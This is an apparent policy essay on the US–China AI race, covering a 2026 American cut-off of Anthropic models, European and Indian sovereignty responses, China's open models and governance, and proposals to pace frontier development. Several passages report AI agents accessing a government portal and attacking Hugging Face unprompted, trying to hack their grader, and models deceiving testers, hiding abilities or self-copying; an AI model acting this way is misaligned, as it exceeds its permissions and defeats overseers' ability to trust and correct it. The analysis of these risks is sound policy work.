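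Shamir disagrees with Salla because companies and governments need the best models to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers exploit them. This makes a rule based on nationality especially hard to defend. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the rule selectively, a criminal with an American passport would have kept access while a Japanese hospital's security team lost it.

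*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, describes the claim that advanced AI is too dangerous to share as a strategy of large technology companies, which can use the alleged danger to justify controlling the technology and the revenue from it. The companies do have an interest in doing so. But Macron and the Commission also accepted that the danger was real, and they gain nothing from keeping Europeans away from American models.

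The cut-off did limited economic harm. Shamir wrote a week after the order that most European businesses didn't need the best Anthropic models, since they could use GPT-5.5 or open models that were only months behind. He also correctly expected access to return, partly because the ban on foreign employees would have crippled Anthropic's own research. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, which greatly overstates what Europe lost.

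A similar order could do far more damage later. Shamir points out that American models are not yet deeply embedded in European public services or critical infrastructure, but in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, American AI runs much of the world economy. Whoever holds power in Washington could then stop work in factories and offices abroad by sending a letter to a few companies. This dependence, which supporters of American leadership count as a success, is the main objection for the dependent countries.

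### Earlier cut-offs

American governments had withheld technology from foreigners before. The French Council cites Adobe, whose document and design software is widely used. Adobe moved to suspend its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an executive order from Trump, but the American government soon licensed it to continue. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. Joe Biden's administration planned limits on AI chip exports that would have treated most of western Europe more favourably than much of eastern Europe.

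The sanctions cases show that American companies will cut off a customer, even a judge from an allied country, when their government requires it. Those sanctions each targeted a particular state or person. The order of June 2026 was much broader, because it made no distinction between a Chinese military laboratory and a bank in Denmark, but it lasted for a much shorter time. The French Council itself thinks a long or large-scale cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud storage, is unlikely.

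The Council also compares the new American approach to China's, since both governments claim control over their companies' models. The comparison weakens the case against American leadership in particular, because China might also restrict access if it led. Chinese agencies have discussed whether foreigners should still be able to download the country's best models. Other countries could keep using the open models they had already downloaded, but they might not be able to get later ones.

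### Depending less on American AI

Many Europeans wanted technological sovereignty before the order. The European Commission had published a Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June, with two new laws, one on chips and one on cloud and AI infrastructure, as well as a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector, according to DigiconAsia (2026). The order made these plans more urgent. When members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee in July, the recent restrictions led them to ask about Europe's reliance on American systems, IAPP reports.

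The shutdown also prompted proposals in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. Other Indians called for more use of open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. These were immediate reactions, and proposing a fund doesn't make a country independent.

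The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European countries built together to compete with American ones. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't match models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats over trade.

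Röttger is probably right about the frontier. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and according to Shamir its models still fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, has fallen far behind in two years, and that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity it would need. A more realistic goal is a model slightly behind the best, which could keep essential services running during a cut-off. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should make sure they produce the second most capable AI as well as the first, though his company would benefit if they tried.

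Contracts alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic was willing to serve its foreign customers but the US government forbade it. Shamir therefore wants Europe to become a partner that American companies can't do without. Europe could host the data centres they need and work with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together with the Netherlands hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. The French Council agrees that data centres might help France in negotiations, but points out that hosting them would not stop Washington from switching off an American service. American law binds the company wherever it keeps its servers. European data centres would therefore give the United States more to lose from a cut-off, but only European models, or open ones that Europeans run themselves, would limit the damage if it happened.

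### Harm by accident

American AI can also harm other countries unintentionally. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, though nobody had told it to attack the portal. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* lists an Australian government website among the systems that advanced models reportedly targeted during testing. Australia's close alliance with the United States did not protect it. An agent from a Chinese or European company could cause the same harm, but the United States is currently the largest source of this danger because American companies build the most capable agents.

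Other governments have few ways to check such systems before release. Britain is in the best position, because its AI Security Institute tests many new models under voluntary arrangements with the companies. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised by Mint. A senior American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, although OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release.

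Washington understandably wants to protect its own systems first, but this could leave allied systems exposed for longer, and fewer independent experts would see a model before the public did. The administration withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The withdrawal restored the institute's access in principle, but also confirmed that this access depends on American policy at the time.

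### Fear among rivals

American leadership in AI can make rivals feel threatened even without an attack. A Chinese or Russian planner who took seriously the White House's goal of dominance, or Aschenbrenner's account of how the leading country could defeat nuclear deterrence, would have reason to build more weapons and to rush AI into military use before it was reliable. Smaller countries nearby would then face a greater risk of war, whichever side they preferred.

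The June order could add to this fear. The French Council thinks it extends American efforts to contain China from chips to models, and that it was also meant to stop Chinese companies from distilling Fable 5. Officials never gave that reason to Anthropic, so this interpretation is uncertain. But Beijing could easily reach the same conclusion, and governments often plan for the worst explanation of a rival's actions.

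American policy is not the only reason for China's ambitions, however, since Beijing published its AI plan in 2017, five years before the American chip controls. If China took the lead, the United States would have the same reasons to arm. Fear among rivals is therefore an objection to any large lead, and a better argument for limiting the race than for preferring a different leader.

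## The case that Chinese leadership would be better, or no worse

Hardly anyone argues in public that China should dominate AI. Chinese leaders say that no country should, and most foreigners who welcome China's progress want it to weaken American dominance rather than replace it. Some people think a Chinese lead would spread the benefits of AI more widely, because Chinese companies publish models that anyone can run. Some think the CCP would stop a dangerous AI sooner than the US government would, because it is so afraid of losing power. Others want neither country to dominate, and value Chinese competition because it stops a few American companies from having the market to themselves.

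The argument from openness has the most evidence, but that evidence comes from a period when China was behind. The argument from control rests largely on guesses about how party officials would behave in an emergency. The argument from balance is the strongest, but it would count against Chinese leadership as soon as China took a commanding lead.

### What China offers other countries

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never before attended in person. In the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he urges countries to encourage open source and says AI must not create a "new historical injustice" for poorer countries. He also objects to "overstretching the national security concept", which probably refers to American export controls. He made three promises:

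- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years
- centres for applying AI, run with six groups of countries that include the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

These promises are modest. The training places come to 1,000 a year for all developing countries combined. A weather-warning system can save lives, but China doesn't need the world's best models to provide one. China could keep all three promises while trailing the United States, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with a lead.

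The conference also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi's government had proposed a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, intended to promote cooperation on AI and its governance. China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July. The list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes ten African countries, among them Kenya and South Africa, and five from South-East Asia. It also includes Brazil, Pakistan and Russia, but not India or any member of the G7 or the European Union. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign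 Representatives* (2026). A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing wants to expand the membership greatly.

United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xi's speech praised the UN's role, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system.

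In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She thinks it has a more attractive offer than China's earlier, largely unsuccessful attempts to set up technology organisations, but she will not believe it is gaining influence until a broader range of countries join. WAICO's aims are general and it has no record yet, so for now it is better evidence of what China wants than of what its leadership would achieve.

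### How far Chinese models have spread

The models are a more substantial offer than the training places. The best adoption figure is still Qwen's nearly one billion downloads, but downloads don't measure the number of users, because one programmer or automated system can download a model many times.

There is less evidence that DeepSeek and Kimi are widely used abroad. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, says that people across Africa use DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models far more than American ones. Gardels reports the remark without figures in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. Kimi K3 ranked third, behind two versions of Claude, on the Vals Index, which measures how capable AI models are rather than how many people use them. Wide use in poorer countries is plausible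 because the models are cheap, but there is little evidence of how many foreign hospitals, ministries or companies now rely on them.

Ng is mainly concerned about American influence, which he thinks Washington has damaged. He argues that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed other governments that the United States could cut off their access to its AI, so they turned to open-weight models, which nobody can take back. This is the strongest part of the case for openness, because the US Department of Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 with a letter, but no government can switch off a copy of Qwen on a server in Jakarta that way.

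Running a model still requires hardware. Ng says that people can run open-weight models on a laptop, which is true of small ones. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires a set of data-centre chips. A country without those chips has to rent computing power from a company that can cut it off.

Enrique Dans of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) makes a broader version of this objection. A country may download a Chinese model for free, he writes, and then depend on Chinese chips, cloud services, updates and security systems to use it. He thinks China publishes its models because openness wins users, sets standards and creates dependence. Whatever China's motive, a clinic that gets a good translation tool for almost nothing still benefits, but it could also come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

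### Whether China would stay open

The talks between Chinese agencies and companies about limiting foreign downloads suggest that this openness could end. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies tells DigiChina that the motive is unclear. Officials may worry that the models are dangerous, or they may want to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

Schaefer sees two other pressures on Chinese companies to stop releasing their models' weights. Larger models cost more to train, so the companies need more revenue, which they can earn more easily by selling access than by giving the weights away. Stronger models also do more harm in the wrong hands. She reads Xi's speech as a sign that China isn't ready to abandon open source, partly because open source offers a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The speech makes a complete ban on open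 releases less likely in the near future, but Xi could change his mind.

A ban would leave existing copies in place, but they would become outdated. A ministry still running Kimi K3 in 2028 would have a two-year-old model, while Chinese and American companies would be using much better ones.

China has been open with its models while trailing, but it might not stay open if it took the lead. A company that is behind has good reason to publish its models, since this can win users who would not pay full price for second best. A company in front could charge for its models, and its government would have more to protect. Alibaba already keeps Qwen3-Max closed.

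American companies also publish open models. Nvidia releases its Nemotron models, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower American barriers to open-source AI. People who value openness therefore have reason to support open models from every country, which is different from wanting China to lead.

Openness also carries a risk that Xi's speech doesn't resolve. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Gardels that he worries about the spread of open models because people can remove their safeguards. Nobody can take back an open model once it has been downloaded, so a criminal gang can keep using it just as a hospital can.

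Beijing's politics would also limit what it shared. Xi promised that AI would respect the diversity of cultures, but Johanna Costigan of DigiChina finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. Taiwan trains the model on local data and in traditional Chinese characters to reduce the island's dependence on China.

### A party that fears losing power

The argument from control appeals to people who worry most about losing control of AI and may like nothing else about the CCP. It draws on remarks by Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

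According to Shih, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of cybersecurity, said at Davos that China must invest in AI but can't go all out until it knows what the brakes are, so it has to develop them at the same time. Shih thinks the party fears that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to take its power. He expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies that use AI, with the job of stopping a system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already has a person or team who can shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has one.

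Some who fear loss of control argue that the more the CCP cares only about staying in charge, the more it can be trusted to stop an AI that escaped its developers. The party is unusually alert to rival powers inside China, and would see a data centre full of artificial geniuses much as it would see a foreign army on its territory. An American government, by contrast, might hear of the danger only when an employee of a private company went public, and might not act until voters were frightened.

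Supporters of this argument also compare how willing each country has been to slow down. In 2023 many prominent people signed an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the companies did not stop. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards. China, meanwhile, has turned down some American chips to build up its own industry. The contrast has weakened now that Amodei has called for American companies to pace their progress. Beijing may also have turned down the chips only because it wants to depend less on the United States.

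### Chinese courts and jobs lost to AI

Employment law provides the clearest Chinese example of another goal limiting the use of AI. In November 2022, a man called Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou as a quality assurance supervisor, on 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He checked language models' answers and filtered out illegal content and private information. According to Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, AI models later took over the work, and the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered compensation of 311,695 yuan, a little over a year's pay.

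Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration, where he won. The company sued in a district court, lost, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published its ruling in April 2026. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or a relocation. The court decided that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change, and that offering him another job at 40% less pay was not reasonable.

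A Beijing arbitration panel had reached a similar decision about a man who collected map data. It found that his employer had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not make him bear the consequences. Officials evidently wanted employers to notice both decisions. Beijing's labour authorities published the panel's decision as a typical case in December 2025, and the Hangzhou court published its own among typical examples shortly before International Workers' Day.

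These decisions could slow the spread of AI a little. A company that can't dismiss a worker has to pay for both the worker and the machine, so it may buy less AI, and AI companies will then earn less. But Thubron explains in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* that employers can still reorganise around AI if they negotiate with workers, retrain them and offer them reasonable alternatives. Zhou was asking for more compensation, so the ruling makes replacement more expensive without forbidding it.

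Chinese companies still have reasons to replace workers with AI. KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that a sluggish economy and rising costs are pushing companies to save money. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) notes that the pressure to adopt AI comes from China's top leaders. Xinhua reports that China expects the use of AI devices and agents to pass 90% by 2030. The court rulings also do little for workers in China's gig economy, who number 320 million according to Chatham House and lack the protections of ordinary employees.

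The cases show that the Chinese state will impose costs on companies to protect jobs, and perhaps to prevent unrest. They are weak evidence about how it would handle dangerous AI, because they don't limit how powerful a model a company may train.

### Whether the party would use the brake in time

When Patel asked what would make officials shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of one that produced material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, faster than censors could remove it. That would be easy to notice. But people trained to protect the party from subversive content may miss a model that hides its abilities during tests or secretly copies itself to another computer, because it might produce nothing a censor would object to.

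Xi's speech suggests that the leadership's concerns may be widening. He called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati says this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but that he may not mean what AI safety researchers mean by it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that, as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing also has more reason to show foreign customers and governments that it takes safety seriously. Neither expert can yet point to actions that would settle whether the leadership's concerns have widened.

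The most serious objection is that officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news. Suppose a party official at an AI company learns that the company's newest model is deceiving its testers. Reporting this would delay a project that the leadership wants, embarrass the official's superiors and perhaps end the official's career. The official might prefer a quick fix and a reassuring report. Soviet secrecy did similar harm at Chernobyl, where some officials and designers knew of reactor flaws that the operators didn't. A Chinese engineer who warned the public might also go to prison, so the warning would have to go through the people who had reason to suppress it.

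American employees can report a danger to journalists, courts or members of Congress, and have more ways to do so than Chinese employees. The United States may therefore be more likely to learn in time that it should stop a company. But a warning helps only if someone has both the power and the will to act on it, and China's government may be better able to stop a company as soon as it decides to. Neither advantage is enough alone, and there isn't good evidence that China's matters more.

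The argument from control also conflicts with the argument from openness. A team at DeepSeek's headquarters can shut down DeepSeek's own service, but it can't shut down copies that people have downloaded in Brazil or Germany. To be able to shut down its best models everywhere, China would have to stop publishing them.

Even if the party could reliably stop dangerous AI, that would help only with the risk of AI escaping its owners' control. If AI remains obedient and the main risk is what its owners do with it, the party's control over the technology would be a reason for fear, since it would give one organisation exactly the power that Amodei warns about. Someone can reasonably find the argument from control attractive only if they think AI is much more likely to escape its owners than to be misused by them.

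### Competition without a winner

Dans thinks the best outcome would be for Chinese competition to break up the American oligopoly, lower prices and create opportunities for Europe, India, Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia. He rejects the question of whether the world would be better off if China won, and doesn't think other countries would gain by replacing one dominant power with another.

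This works because customers can switch providers. Foreign companies coped with losing Fable 5 because they had other models to turn to. If the nearest alternative had been two years behind, the cut-off would have hurt them far more and given Washington more power over them. Third countries therefore have an interest in a small gap between the leader and its closest rival. This counts against the American lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, and equally against a Chinese lead of that size.

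Chinese leaders also speak of balance. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Xi told the Shanghai conference that no single country should dominate AI. In *Beyond the AI race* (China Daily, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University contrasts countries that treat AI as a strategic asset with those that regard it as a global public good, and places China in the second group. Both statements serve the interests of a country that is behind in AI. A better test would be whether China kept saying this, and kept publishing its best models, if it took the lead.

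Warwick Powell, an Australian academic who also writes for the Chinese news site Guancha, comes closer than most to defending Chinese leadership outright in *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* He describes the American approach as "techno-colonialism", in which a few companies charge the world for access and control the systems it depends on. He prefers China's approach because its models are open and cheap. Prices are low partly because of electricity, which he puts at about four cents a kilowatt-hour for industry in important Chinese regions, against 12 in the United States.

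Yet even Powell wants what he calls a "Digital Westphalia", in which each country would control its own data and adapt open models to its own needs. The name refers to the peace of 1648, which many people associate with state sovereignty. However, he judges the United States by how it has used its power, but China largely by what Xi has promised. Cheap electricity is no reason to expect China to show restraint, and a country that moved from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's would still depend on a foreign supplier.

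Two dominant powers could be worse for some countries than one. Washington and Beijing could each demand that their customers stop using the other's technology, which would leave smaller countries with one supplier again. They could also agree on rules between themselves and present them to everyone else. Xiao says the two leading AI powers share a responsibility to cooperate. They may well need to, but an agreement between them would not give every nation the seat at the table that Guterres asked for.

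The balance could also end quite soon. Chinese companies stay close to the frontier partly by distilling American models, and foreigners benefit because the companies publish the resulting models. Washington could stop much of the distillation, or Beijing could stop the companies from publishing theirs. A country gains from the rivalry only while it can change suppliers, so it needs software that works with several models and enough computing power of its own to run at least one of them.

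## The case for limiting the competition itself

People who want to limit the competition worry less about who is ahead than about how fast both countries are developing AI, because losing control of it or fighting a nuclear war would harm the leader too. They include philosophers, employees of the leading AI companies and, since September 2026, the heads of several of those companies. They make a good case that a race would be dangerous even for the winner, but a weaker one that either country could safely slow down while the other carried on.

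### Three dangers

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing to AGI runs three risks. A rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

The first danger is that the United States might lose the race, since at most one country can win. The paper argues that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence but could start if Americans keep announcing a race. This is a reason not to provoke a rival, but once the rival is racing, a country that holds back is even more likely to fall behind.

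The danger of war depends mainly on what governments believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let software decide when to launch. AI capabilities are also harder to assess than missile stockpiles, so both sides could expect to win a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict to begin.

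Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a deliberate first strike is likely. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over harmless-looking data centres. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. The risk of a first strike would therefore rise mostly if one side saw that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly.

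People could lose control of AI because developers may fail to give it the goals they intend. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and capable models often earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. Developers can't infer a model's goals from good behaviour alone, and the newest models can often detect when they are being tested. A superintelligent AI could harm people without hating them, for example by using resources they need.

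Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more, but such an AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found no grounds for great confidence either that the danger was large or that it didn't exist.

The other claim is that racing makes developers less careful. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. This danger is the strongest argument for limiting both sides, because it threatens the winner as much as the loser.

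### Whether racing pays

Even a dangerous race can be hard to avoid if each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the competition between states doesn't have to be one.

They begin by granting what supporters of racing usually assume:

- AGI is possible soon.
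- Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- The rival is racing or soon will be.

They then score each outcome for one country and change the scores as their argument proceeds. Only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
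| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score for a race between the two countries falls because misaligned AI is only one of the five catastrophes considered. The others are misuse of an obedient AI, preventive war, a series of shocks that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Preventing these four requires laws and agreements as well as better engineering, and laws and agreements take time.

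Racing also weakens safety research. Discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if competitive pressure keeps its developer from stopping. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The score for racing alone falls because AGI might not bring domination. An AI at "level 30" might let its owner dominate a country whose AI is at level 15, but perhaps not one only slightly behind. The country behind could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

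Yet by the scores in the last column, racing is never the worse choice as long as the rival's decision is fixed. If the rival holds back, a country scores 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion therefore depends on their claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which would take both countries from 3 to 1. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

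They also say that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. In that case, a country might do better to hold back even if its rival raced, provided that one country racing was much less dangerous than two.

Countries could make racing alone less attractive by agreeing to punish cheating with sanctions, or by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, because threats of sabotage could lead to war. Such threats would also eventually stop working, because better software and chips would make huge data centres unnecessary.

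### Safety rules in one country

Proposals for limiting the race range from domestic safety rules to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Domestic rules are the least demanding, because one country can adopt them without its rival's consent. Laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, test for dangers such as AI helping people develop biological weapons, report bad results and protect whistleblowers.

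In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated what such rules would cost. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work and assumed it would spend $25 billion to $75 billion training its next major model, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the cost of training.

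People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and technology to track chips. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, these rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Selling China advanced chips, by contrast, would cut the American advantage in computing power to about two times, according to an estimate he cited.

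Alexander assumes that the rules stay light and that computing power mainly determines the quality of a model. He accepts that ten rules, each adding 10% to the cost of training, could matter in a close race. Together they would double that cost and halve a tenfold advantage.

His figures also largely leave out lost time. American models lead by six or seven months, so a rule that delayed development by two months would use up about a third of that lead, even if the rule cost almost nothing. His estimate is convincing for the laws he discusses, but it doesn't show that a deliberate slowdown would do little harm.

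### Warnings, a shared slowdown and a ban

Other proposals require some cooperation but leave each country free to set its own pace. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to the alignment problem, since no government gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

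Governments can also warn each other about accidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes American steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. If an AI escaped, a warning from one country could help the other contain it, and the hotline would not slow either country down.

A coordinated slowdown would require more. An older plan, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to stop work on models that fail tests for dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to do so, rely on a shared auditor, or obey a law requiring it. In September 2026, the state lawmakers behind three American AI laws urged companies to coordinate the pace of AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

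The most ambitious proposal is to prohibit superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people endorsed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. They want a ban until most scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. A ban on both countries would require a treaty. Rendall and colleagues warn that more efficient software may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so governments would have to monitor more and more computers.

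### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Almost a quarter of the signers were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Institute for Progress later counted over 1,300 signers.

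The signers said AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees know the technology better than most outsiders, so their concern deserves weight. But the companies gave up nothing by endorsing the statement, and many people who want the option of slowing down may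 still oppose using it.

### Amodei's plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

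He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

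Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By then he also wanted legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now thinks there is plenty to study.

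Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

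Amodei's business interests complicate his appeal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development could help whoever is ahead when it starts. This doesn't make the dangers less real, but it is a reason to let governments and independent experts set the limits.

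### Slowing down while staying ahead

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei still wants the chip controls and action against distillation that Anthropic sought in May, as well as better protection against model theft, alongside the slowdown. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a conflict between slowing down and widening the lead.

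Within the United States and its allies, the two aims are reasonably compatible, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, as the AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier*.

But the current American lead is shorter than the extra time Amodei wants. If American companies took an extra year and China kept its present speed, China would reach the same abilities about half a year before them. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months if China were unable to follow American companies, but even that would cover only one extra year, not two. His plan therefore works only if China slows down too, either because it depends on American progress or because it agrees to.

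The two aims conflict most in an agreement with China. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Beijing could accept the lowest level without giving up its ambitions, but at the higher levels it would have to promise not to catch up while Washington restricted its access to chips. The newspaper cites a formal model in which greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than fewer chips, leads the trailing country to stop racing.

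In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei can answer that he wants to slow down because he doesn't assume this. His plan is coherent as preparation for a short American slowdown, but it would be a more credible offer to China if Washington were willing to relax some chip restrictions in return for limits it could verify.

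### What a slowdown could cost

People can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a slowdown. If only American companies slowed down, China, whose government is less accountable, could take the lead, and the world would face much the same risk of losing control of AI. American researchers might also lose access to the most advanced models, which they need for safety work. Even Bauschard, a critic of the race, thinks the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

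Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a one-year slowdown could mean that many patients die before their treatment arrives.

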